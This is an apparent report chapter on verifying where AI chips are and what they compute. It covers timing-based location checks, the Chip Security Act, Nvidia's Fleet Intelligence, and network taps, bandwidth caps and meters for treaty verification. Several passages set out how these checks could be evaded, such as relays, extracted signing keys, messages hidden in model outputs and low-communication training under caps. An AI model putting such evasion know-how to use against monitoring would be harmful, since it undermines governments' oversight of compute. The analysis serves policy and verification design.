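The signing key inside an AI chip can also help show where the chip is. Location verification means checking a chip's whereabouts by inspecting the site, relying on a company's statement, or timing the chip's replies to servers in known places. American lawmakers want it because smugglers have been moving Nvidia chips into China in breach of export controls. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months.

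Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### How the timing works

A timing check uses the same signed exchange as attestation, but the server that asks the question is at a known location and records how long the chip takes to reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply that arrives after $t$ milliseconds came from a distance $d$ of at most

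$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ km}.$$

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km of the server. A chip that replies to a Singapore server that quickly can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the signal's round trip alone would take 26 milliseconds.

Radio links and some newer kinds of fiber carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that figure, which widens the 5-millisecond circle to a radius of 750 km and still excludes Shenzhen. The table gives the shortest possible reply time to a server in Singapore at both speeds.

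| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Ordinary fiber | Speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Jakarta | 890 km | 8.9 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |

Real replies take longer than this because cables bend, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can add delay but can't remove the travel time, so a chip can't appear closer than it is. A smuggler could leave a relay in Singapore to pass each question on to a chip in Shenzhen, but the reply would still be delayed by the trip to Shenzhen and back.

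Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute. Transformer explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

The equipment for timing checks is cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, that the firmware update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million and that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is little more than 1% of the value of the chips that the Financial Times traced to China in three months. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the checks may not need a dedicated network.

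### What a reply leaves unknown

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds could be in Kuala Lumpur or parts of Indonesia. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, since each reply time defines a circle around the server and the chip must lie inside all of them, but every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to a circle's radius. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through fiber and back.

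That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but confirming which country a chip is in is harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply in well under 2 milliseconds to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam.

A slow reply proves little, since the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't reply could be in Shenzhen, but it could also be broken, in storage or on a private network with no outside connection. A check would still be useful against the shell companies, because the exporter would learn within days or weeks that the chips in a shipment had stopped replying, when they would be easier to trace.

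Timing checks also depend on each chip's key staying secret. Anyone who extracted a key could put it in an ordinary server in Singapore and have that server answer for a chip anywhere in the world. The checks therefore work better against a smuggler hiding thousands of chips than against a government that can open a few and extract their keys.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without moving it, which is why separate US rules cover remote access.

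### How the Chip Security Act changed in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a week later. The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, but it had to use techniques that were feasible on the day the act became law, so the bill did not require a redesigned chip. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering.

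The bill applied to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as first exports, so an older chip would need the feature when its owner legally resold it abroad. That closes the gap a CALEA-style exemption for old equipment would leave, though smugglers would ignore the rule.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill. In July 2025, it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, Transformer reports. In March 2026, the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

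By then the bill had become less demanding. An August 2025 House text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had already extended the first deadline to a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the May 2025 version with the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
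| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for assessing further mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| If the assessment favors further mechanisms | Commerce must require them within two more years | Commerce may require them within two more years |

The March text would let Commerce choose among on-site audits, statements by companies and timed signals, and any one of these would be enough. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls the audits "periodic", which does not guarantee surprise, so an owner with enough warning could move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. If the act became law in December 2026 on the March schedule, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027, and any stronger one might not apply until December 2030. If the stock of AI chips kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 2.5-fold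 in the first year.

The committee approved the weaker text 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate does not include what chipmakers and their customers would spend on the mechanisms.

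Ten new employees may not be enough if Commerce chooses timed signals. At the H100 replacement rate of 0.82% a year mentioned earlier, about 8,200 of every million exported chips would stop signaling each year just because they had failed, or 820 for each new employee. They would also be writing regulations and processing licenses. Nvidia could resolve many of these cases by asking for the broken part back, but the government would then be relying on the seller to decide which chips had really failed.

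In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the three measures on December 3. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

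As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was very likely to be in the defense bill, but it was not yet law and negotiators had not released the final text. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, failed at this stage a year earlier, when Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove it from the previous defense bill. Faisal describes the current version of the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so Commerce may still be able to choose a method that never contacts the chip.

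### Nvidia's own tracking software

While Congress debated whether tracking chips was feasible, Nvidia built software that could do some of it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional service for customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three advertised uses: seeing where a customer's GPUs are around the world, monitoring their condition and verifying their integrity cryptographically. The software uses server operating data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

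Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had been more forthcoming in private. He said the company's representatives answered technical questions about the act's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster also has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's next step made it more believable.

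On November 30, Nvidia said it would require non-US neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the hardware is still there. It gave no start date for the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a separate report that cloud providers in that region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

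The technology had been available for nearly a year by then, but the political pressure had changed, since Huang was due to testify about export controls three days later.

According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, 100,000 GPUs would provide only about 1% of the 53 million H100-equivalents the world may have at the end of 2026. The new requirement will increase that share, but it does not cover American data centers, foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, or chips from other makers.

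### Which parts could still change

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection now looks overstated. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can estimate the location of chips that customers had already installed, without a new die or board. The association could still be right that a mandate would be hard to enforce. Nobody has published a test of Fleet Intelligence against smugglers trying to fool it, and a tool that can identify the country of a cooperative customer's chip may do much worse against someone with physical access and a reason to cheat.

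The lack of location checks was therefore not a case of lock-in, at least for chips that can sign messages. The H100 already had the keys that make a timing check possible. Nvidia had included them for commercial reasons, years before any government had decided to use such checks. Without the keys, anyone could have answered in a chip's place, and a similar check might have needed new hardware.

Software can add location checks to old chips only if their owners cooperate, though. A smuggler who already has 10,000 H100s in Shenzhen will not install Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia can't make installing it a condition of future sales if the smuggler buys through a new shell company every time. A government can add the check later at little cost, but it may never recover the records of where chips went in the meantime, which are hard to reconstruct after a shell company has disappeared.

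Nvidia's control of the tool would be harder to change than the tool itself. The company wrote the software, runs the service and decides which customers have to use it. For now the requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, so the company could drop it if political attention shifted. The requirement would also be harder to enforce in a slump, when customers with enough chips depend less on Nvidia. The Chip Security Act would give the checks a legal basis, but Commerce might meet its deadline by adopting Nvidia's existing system.

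A regulator or an international body could run the timing servers instead. Any party the chip answers can measure the delay, and can check the signature if it has the matching public key. Nvidia would have to supply those keys and let the chips answer outside servers, and customers would have to allow the traffic through their networks. The technical cost would probably be small, going by the IAPS estimates. The main obstacle is that Nvidia has little reason to give up control, and the US government has little reason to ask it to as long as the audits provide what the government needs. Nvidia's control could become locked in once auditors and cloud companies have built their routines around Fleet Intelligence, but the requirement is less than a week old and has no start date.

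### From smuggling to wider oversight

Knowing where chips are helps with any oversight that begins by counting them. The 2025 Senate text would have allowed, but not required, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad. The March 2026 text also made this optional. Rehman argues that it should be mandatory because the records could later help verify a treaty. A list of where chips were in 2027 would give treaty inspectors somewhere to start looking for hidden ones.

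Location records would not show those inspectors what the chips were training. Other Nvidia software gives more information about the work chips are doing. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) describes a platform that Nvidia launched on October 22, 2026, for data center operators. It combines data from GPUs, networks, storage and job-scheduling software, and an operator can use it to trace a slow training job to the component causing the delay. Large operators therefore have a commercial reason to keep detailed records of which jobs ran on which chips.

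Operators themselves use Minerva to find faults. A regulator could order an operator to hand over the records, but an operator with something to hide could edit them first. Logs signed by the chips would be much better evidence. The 2025 Senate bill required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods" within a year of passage, and that public study might have brought the two kinds of monitoring together. Under the March 2026 schedule, the assessment of further mechanisms would come a year later, and Commerce would not have to act on it.

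Location checks designed to catch smuggling could also get in the way of wider oversight. Both the act and Nvidia's requirement apply to chips abroad, so neither would produce a record of the chips in American data centers. Congress might consider the tracking problem solved once exports were covered. A system that let Washington track chips abroad while nobody tracked those in the United States would also be a poor starting point for a treaty, because other governments would have grounds to see monitoring as something the United States does to them.

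The timing method favors neither side. Chinese officials could in principle put a server near an American data center and measure the same delays. They would need the American owner's permission and some assurance that Nvidia had not kept copies of the chips' private keys. None of this has happened yet, so it is a matter of judgment whether the smuggling tool would prevent the adoption of a more balanced system. The servers and records could be useful to a treaty, but the greater danger is that other governments will associate the tool with US export controls and refuse anything that resembles it.

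### The backdoor dispute

That association caused trouble even before Fleet Intelligence existed. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that both were bad ideas for GPUs.

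A timing check needs much less access to a chip than a backdoor would give, because the chip only has to return a signed number. Transformer notes that the check does not expose the data a chip is processing or require a kill switch. The critics are therefore wrong, on the narrow technical question, to equate location checks with backdoors.

But Chinese officials had some basis for worrying about later measures. The Senate bill directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. This was only a study, but the due-process protection in one draft of the act may not reassure a Chinese company, especially when Nvidia controls the chip's firmware and a later update could add functions to the original check.

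Monitoring software also gives attackers another target, as the wiretap feature did in Greece, even if everyone involved has good intentions. Martin reports that Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence as open source, so outsiders can examine what it collects and where it sends the data. That is a good answer to fears about the monitoring program, but it does not cover the chip's firmware.

An owner could reduce the risk further by putting a gateway between the chip and the internet that lets through only a short question and a signed reply. If the gateway added a tenth of a millisecond of delay, the possible distance would grow by only 10 km. The owner would have to trust the timing server only with the chip's identity and approximate location. A system that also sent operating data to Nvidia would require the gateway to let more data through, and so would require more trust from the owner.

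Nvidia's long reluctance to endorse the act makes commercial sense even if the technical fears are exaggerated. Closed firmware makes it hard for foreign customers to tell a harmless location check from a harmful feature, and some may prefer a supplier whose government asks for neither.

### Whether tracking pushes buyers toward Chinese chips

Critics of the act warn that customers will turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers if Washington requires tracking. No US tracking mandate has taken effect, so sales before and after one can't be compared. The events in China after the H20 summons are the closest thing to a test, and they are hard to interpret.

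In August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, although Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling it. The timing fits the warning, but Chinese buyers had a separate reason to doubt their supply, because Washington had blocked the chip for about three months that spring. China was also building up its own industry, with reported plans to triple its output of AI chips in 2026 and rapid growth at Cambricon, a Chinese designer. Those plans gave the government a reason to steer buyers away from Nvidia whether or not Congress was considering tracking, and the proposal may just have been a convenient argument.

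The later figures have the same problem. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips to China under license and has told investors to expect no revenue there, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the country in its latest quarter. One of the bills now attached to the defense package would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese companies that can't legally buy an advanced chip aren't choosing between a tracked one and an untracked one. Smuggling shows that some of them want Nvidia's hardware enough to break the law for it, but not that they would accept tracking, because a smuggled chip avoids it.

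Buyers in other countries do have a choice, and the little evidence available suggests that many would accept the checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller of Nvidia hardware with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers, but that the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval for GPUs. One reseller's view may not represent the whole market, but it shows how the incentive could work. The 2025 Senate bill included the same trade, with a provision for Commerce to consider looser export limits for chips with approved security mechanisms.

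Chinese suppliers would also need enough chips to sell. In 2025, Transformer wrote that Huawei was far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, and that China had limited manufacturing capacity and huge demand at home. Tracking is more likely to drive buyers away if that gap closes.

Nvidia's new requirement may soon provide better evidence because it applies to non-US neoclouds but not to other foreign buyers. If those neoclouds began ordering noticeably more Chinese chips than the other buyers, tracking would be a plausible cause. Researchers would have to account for the remote-access rules that took effect the same month, which impose new license requirements in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

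A shift to Chinese hardware would be harder to reverse than the absence of a location check, because the buyers' software and staff would adapt to the new chips, which Nvidia could not update. Huawei could build a similar check, but it would be under a Chinese company's control. A treaty covering American and Chinese chips would then require makers in both countries to share public keys with the same inspectors.

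## Monitoring devices added to existing data centers

Devices attached to a data center's cables or power supply monitor the chips from outside, so they need less help from chipmakers than attestation does and can cover chips that are already running. If such devices are cheap and hard to fool, the lack of oversight features in today's chips matters much less. They are therefore the strongest evidence against lock-in, although most have not been seriously tested.

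### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival governments could check what thousands of AI chips had done over several months without exposing confidential models or data. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Use with chips already installed | Main weakness |
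|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips sign records of their own work | Only if the existing features are secure enough | Flaws in the hardware may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Devices record or fingerprint data passing between machines | Yes, except on the fastest links between chips | Nobody has a complete method for analyzing the data |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power draw and other signs with the declared work | Yes | Wide margins of error |
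| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Yes, with no new equipment | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Yes, with no new equipment | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence themselves | Yes, even without the owner's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

On-chip features could record a chip's work most precisely, but they are the hardest to correct. Replacing 4 million H100s because of a security flaw would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. If every form of oversight had to rely on the chip, a careless design could easily become locked in.

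The layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might report a violation or reveal one by accident. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know what a company is training.

Technicians can add taps and sensors to existing equipment, but auditors then have to infer a chip's activity from outside. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around all the technical layers of verification until research had made substantial progress. Researchers have since worked out one kind of network tap in much more detail.

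### Checking traffic without reading it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every cable that carries information between a data center and the outside world. The operator would cut the cluster's other outside connections.

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't easily carry a message either.

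2. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the auditor. The operator stores the contents.

3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data, along with the inputs and model that produced it, to a separate checking facility.

4. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash.

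The operator can't substitute a false record, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The auditor doesn't need to check every record. The formula for finding altered chips in a random sample applies here too, so 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of the total traffic.

A company that secretly trained a new model in such a cluster would have difficulty sending it out unnoticed, because the file would be very large. If the company instead used the model to serve customers from inside the cluster, its answers would not match a rerun of the declared model. But taps at the building's edge might not reveal secret work whose result fits in a short message, such as the answer to a research question. Auditors would need other evidence that the declared work had kept the chips busy.

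A data center with 100,000 Hopper-generation GPUs might generate 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second. In the least efficient format, each token is sent in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of a data center that size. Sending several tokens together and compressing the records could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

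### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

If the auditor supplied the processor that computes the hashes, the operator would worry that it was leaking business secrets, and if the operator supplied it, the auditor would worry about forged hashes. FlexHEG, which puts a guarantee processor beside each AI chip, has the same problem because both sides have to trust that processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

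Their gateway relies on optics instead. The auditor supplies the hash processor, and a passive splitter on its outgoing fiber diverts part of the light to the operator, who sees every bit sent to the auditor. Since the operator also has the original data, it can compute the hashes on its own machines and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Another component lets light travel in only one direction, so the operator can watch the signal without altering it.

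The operator also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the processor signals through delays. The auditor watches that device through another splitter. To generate the random numbers that replace the header fields, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

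An auditor can still work out a very short message from its hash. If each hash covered one token and the rest of the packet were predictable, the auditor could compute hashes for all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together, would prevent this. But the more traffic each hash covers, the more work the facility has to repeat to check it. Checking a single hash that covered a month of traffic would mean repeating a month of work.

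Even with the splitters, someone who gained control of the gateway might be able to read customers' messages, because the proposed layout puts the gateway where those messages have already been decrypted. The operator would need to guard the gateway as well as the fiber leaving it.

### A checking facility for both sides

Both sides must also be able to trust the facility that repeats the computation, because it would handle the operator's models and customer data, and the auditor would rely on its results. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides physically secure it. The auditor would provide and run the computers, while the operator's side would control the area around them, block radio signals and check people for storage devices as they leave. Only a small, agreed amount of information would leave the facility, possibly just "pass" or "fail".

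Both sides still have to agree on which chips to use. AI chips of different designs can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the auditor can most easily reproduce the operator's work on the same kind of chip. But the auditor may suspect that the operator's government has tampered with those chips. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that imitating the chips on trusted hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computing, which is practical only for very small checks.

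*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) also proposes taps to collect evidence and isolated facilities to evaluate it, and aims for a system that operators can quickly add to existing data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a scheme combining verification hardware in data centers with one mutually verified data center could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues list building small trusted clusters among the remaining challenges. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests using security features in existing chips, but neither side had to assume that a hostile government controlled the hardware.

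### Low equipment costs and little testing

The traffic leaving a data center is small compared with the traffic inside it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would send customers about 600 gigabits a second. Network taps sized for 100 times that traffic would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, a total of $885,000. A comparable data center, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01% to the cost.

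At the same rate, taps for all 53 million H100-equivalents that may exist at the end of 2026 would need about $235 million of equipment. This figure excludes installation, guards, inspections, data storage and the checking facilities, and costs would be higher if the chips were spread over many small sites. Even if the full cost were 20 times as high, it would be less than 1% of the four largest spenders' planned capital investment for 2026.

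Tapping the optical links between chips inside the data center would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the site's total cost. These links would carry too much data to record in full, so auditors would put splitters on all the chosen links and sample them at random. The samples could help reveal secret work that never leaves the building.

These estimates are theoretical, and the engineering behind them is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000-GPU data center in their example would need about 320,000. They did not build the gateway, and they say the whole arrangement still needs testing. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

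Some components have a longer record. The German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial taps to record trading traffic, in an industry where some traders try to hide what they are doing. Other systems have scrubbed packet headers at more than 100 gigabits a second. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Ulyssean built prototype network taps in 2025 and Amodo did so in 2026.

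The most serious unsolved problem in the gateway design is that an operator could hide information in a model's answers. Rerunning an AI model may not give exactly the same output, and a checker that tolerates small differences leaves room for a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could leak an entire model this way within days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would mostly fix this. DeepSeek released software in 2026 that does so with apparently little loss of speed, so the problem looks solvable. The gateway also can't detect signals that leave the building by other routes, so auditors would depend on good physical security.

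### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Network equipment can also restrict what a cluster does. Training a large model is split across thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model's weights. A group of chips running a finished model only needs to receive questions and send answers. A low speed limit on the links between groups would therefore hinder large training runs but still let the chips serve customers.

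Scher and Thiergart worked out an example using Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, each group has to send about 810 gigabytes at every training step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the required rate is

$$\frac{810 \text{ GB}}{6.2 \text{ s}} \approx 131 \text{ GB/s}.$$

Running the model requires about 85 kilobytes a second per group, roughly 1.5 million times less than ordinary training. But developers can train with much less communication by compressing the gradients and combining them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method reduces communication 100-fold, which together would lower the rate required for training to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, which would slow even this kind of training about 100-fold.

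The limit is about one and a half times what the model needs to serve customers, so it leaves little room for error. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would need equipment that occasionally allowed fast connections, perhaps once every 48 hours, and then returned to the low speed.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea of limiting traffic between servers in July 2026, using four A100 GPUs in two servers. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, which was below the researchers' chosen limit of 1 megabyte a second but more than five times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested. A limit strict enough to stop efficient training could therefore also interrupt a legitimate image service.

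The researchers also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. It cut the data sent between them from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. A hard cap would have been less effective against DiLoCo than against ordinary training. At 1 megabyte a second, sending 10 terabytes takes about 116 days, but sending 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours.

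Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable" because the operator runs it on its own machines. They think a basic version would take a few person-weeks to deploy. Amodo has separately prototyped limits that run on network processors in the server trays. Measuring traffic may require little new hardware, since *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes switches that already record bandwidth at microsecond intervals to find slow machines. Auditors would still need assurance that the operator hadn't altered the readings.

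To enforce a limit on an existing network, the operator would have to downgrade the connections between groups or replace them, using equipment whose setting an inspector could see. Cameras and surprise visits could then show whether anyone had changed the setting, and shielding could block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible in less than two years. The limit would also be easy to undo, so governments could relax it if large training runs became safer, but a government that left the treaty could also quickly restore full speed.

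Changes in how models are trained are a bigger threat to bandwidth limits than the cost of the equipment. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so most of the computation looks like ordinary use, and bandwidth limits might not stop it. The limits also can't prevent training that fits inside one group of chips. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to train a leading model, so a limit at the edge of a pod would do little unless Google also divided the chips inside it into smaller groups.

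### Construction choices that make taps cheap or expensive

The low estimate for taps at a building's edge depends on the building having few outside connections. Every outside connection needs a tap, including those technicians use to manage the machines. An operator that routes these connections through a few accessible points needs fewer devices and makes inspections easier. Separate networks for customer traffic, storage and communication between chips also help, because auditors can follow a physical cable instead of trusting labels on the data.

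Companies are starting to link separate data centers, which makes taps at the edge less practical. 1Finity (2026) describes extending the network that connects AI chips inside a data center to other sites, and AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) advertises a network card for the same purpose. Cankaya's estimate allows for 60 terabits a second leaving the building from 200,000 GPUs, but the training links from one unit of 256 GPUs can carry about 205 terabits a second. If those links left the building, auditors would have to sample the traffic, and a device that recorded every packet would no longer be cheap.

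The type of optical fiber also affects the cost of taps inside the building. Some short links use multimode fiber, which works with cheaper lasers but usually loses too much signal when a splitter diverts part of the light. Single-mode fiber is easier to tap. Cankaya estimates that choosing tap-compatible links at purchase adds about 0.1% to the total cost of a data center, compared with about 1% for replacing them later. For a $9.3 billion site, that is about $9 million at purchase or $93 million later.

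Installing the fiber late costs ten times as much as installing it early, but that is still only 1% of the site's cost, so the fiber alone would not lock in a lack of oversight. Fewer sites should face the extra cost over time, because the industry is moving to single-mode fiber for reasons unrelated to oversight.

Cabling also affects whether monitoring devices can be added later. A splitter that diverts 5% of the light weakens the main signal by up to about half a decibel, including losses at the joints. Running cables directly between machines, without patch panels, removes two connectors and saves about 0.7 decibels, which more than offsets the splitter's loss. If builders use up the whole signal margin, even the small loss from a splitter may cause more links to fail.

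The gateway also needs power, a lockable space near the outgoing fibers and a route for the cable that carries hashes to the auditor. The IAEA recommends similar provisions for nuclear plants. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes much further, describing purpose-built sites that divide systems into isolated sections and use one-way links to protect models from theft. Such sites would suit an auditor who wanted few exits for data, but their restrictions on software and access make them impractical for many uses.

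Traffic inside Nvidia's 72-GPU racks is harder to monitor because copper cables connect the chips, and a simple splitter works only on light. Tapping copper would require changes by the company that makes the rack's switches or signal boosters. Cankaya expects at least a year of development before manufacturing could begin. Nvidia plans racks with 576 GPUs, which would put more of the traffic out of reach.

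Encryption could also hide the traffic. An operator can usually save the keys and let the checking facility decrypt the data later. But confidential computing is meant to keep keys from the operator, so the protection that Nvidia built into its Rubin racks could also keep out an auditor. An operator might be able to turn off the encryption, but that would remove the protection some customers chose for their models. On-chip attestation might supply some of the missing evidence, but the auditor would then have to trust Nvidia's chip again.

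### Who would have to agree

Interrupting a data center to install monitoring equipment could cost more than the equipment itself. Cankaya gives the example of a 256-GPU unit that earns $100,000 a day by selling 50 billion tokens. If every unit in a 200,000-GPU site earned that much, an hour offline would cost about $3.3 million, nearly four times the price of the taps at the site's edge. Technicians could avoid most of this loss if the site had spare connections and its contracts allowed them to work on one link at a time. A gateway that failed later could also cut off customers, so operators would want backup equipment and an agreement about who pays for outages.

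If a lease leaves out inspection rights, more than one party may be able to refuse an inspection. At Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from the company that built it, the owner would have to allow changes to the building and Anthropic would have to provide evidence about its models. Customers might also object, because some AI services promise to delete conversations immediately and the auditor would need the operator to keep them. Changing those promises could take longer than installing the gateway.

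For a treaty, the governments would also have to choose an auditor, set up the checking facility and agree on what to do when a record failed to match. Most of this doesn't depend on which chips the data center contains. An operator could install taps at the edge of its building before the governments had settled everything, and start storing hashes and the matching data for auditors to check later. But the stored hashes would not cover anything the cluster did before the taps were installed.

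## Metering computation and electricity

Network taps record the data leaving a building but reveal little about how hard the chips inside are working. Meters can provide some of that evidence, often using equipment already in place. Utilities measure a data center's electricity use to bill for it, and cloud companies count the hours customers use their chips. Texas has also begun to require equipment that lets grid operators cut off power to large new customers in an emergency.

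### Electricity, chip-hours and operations

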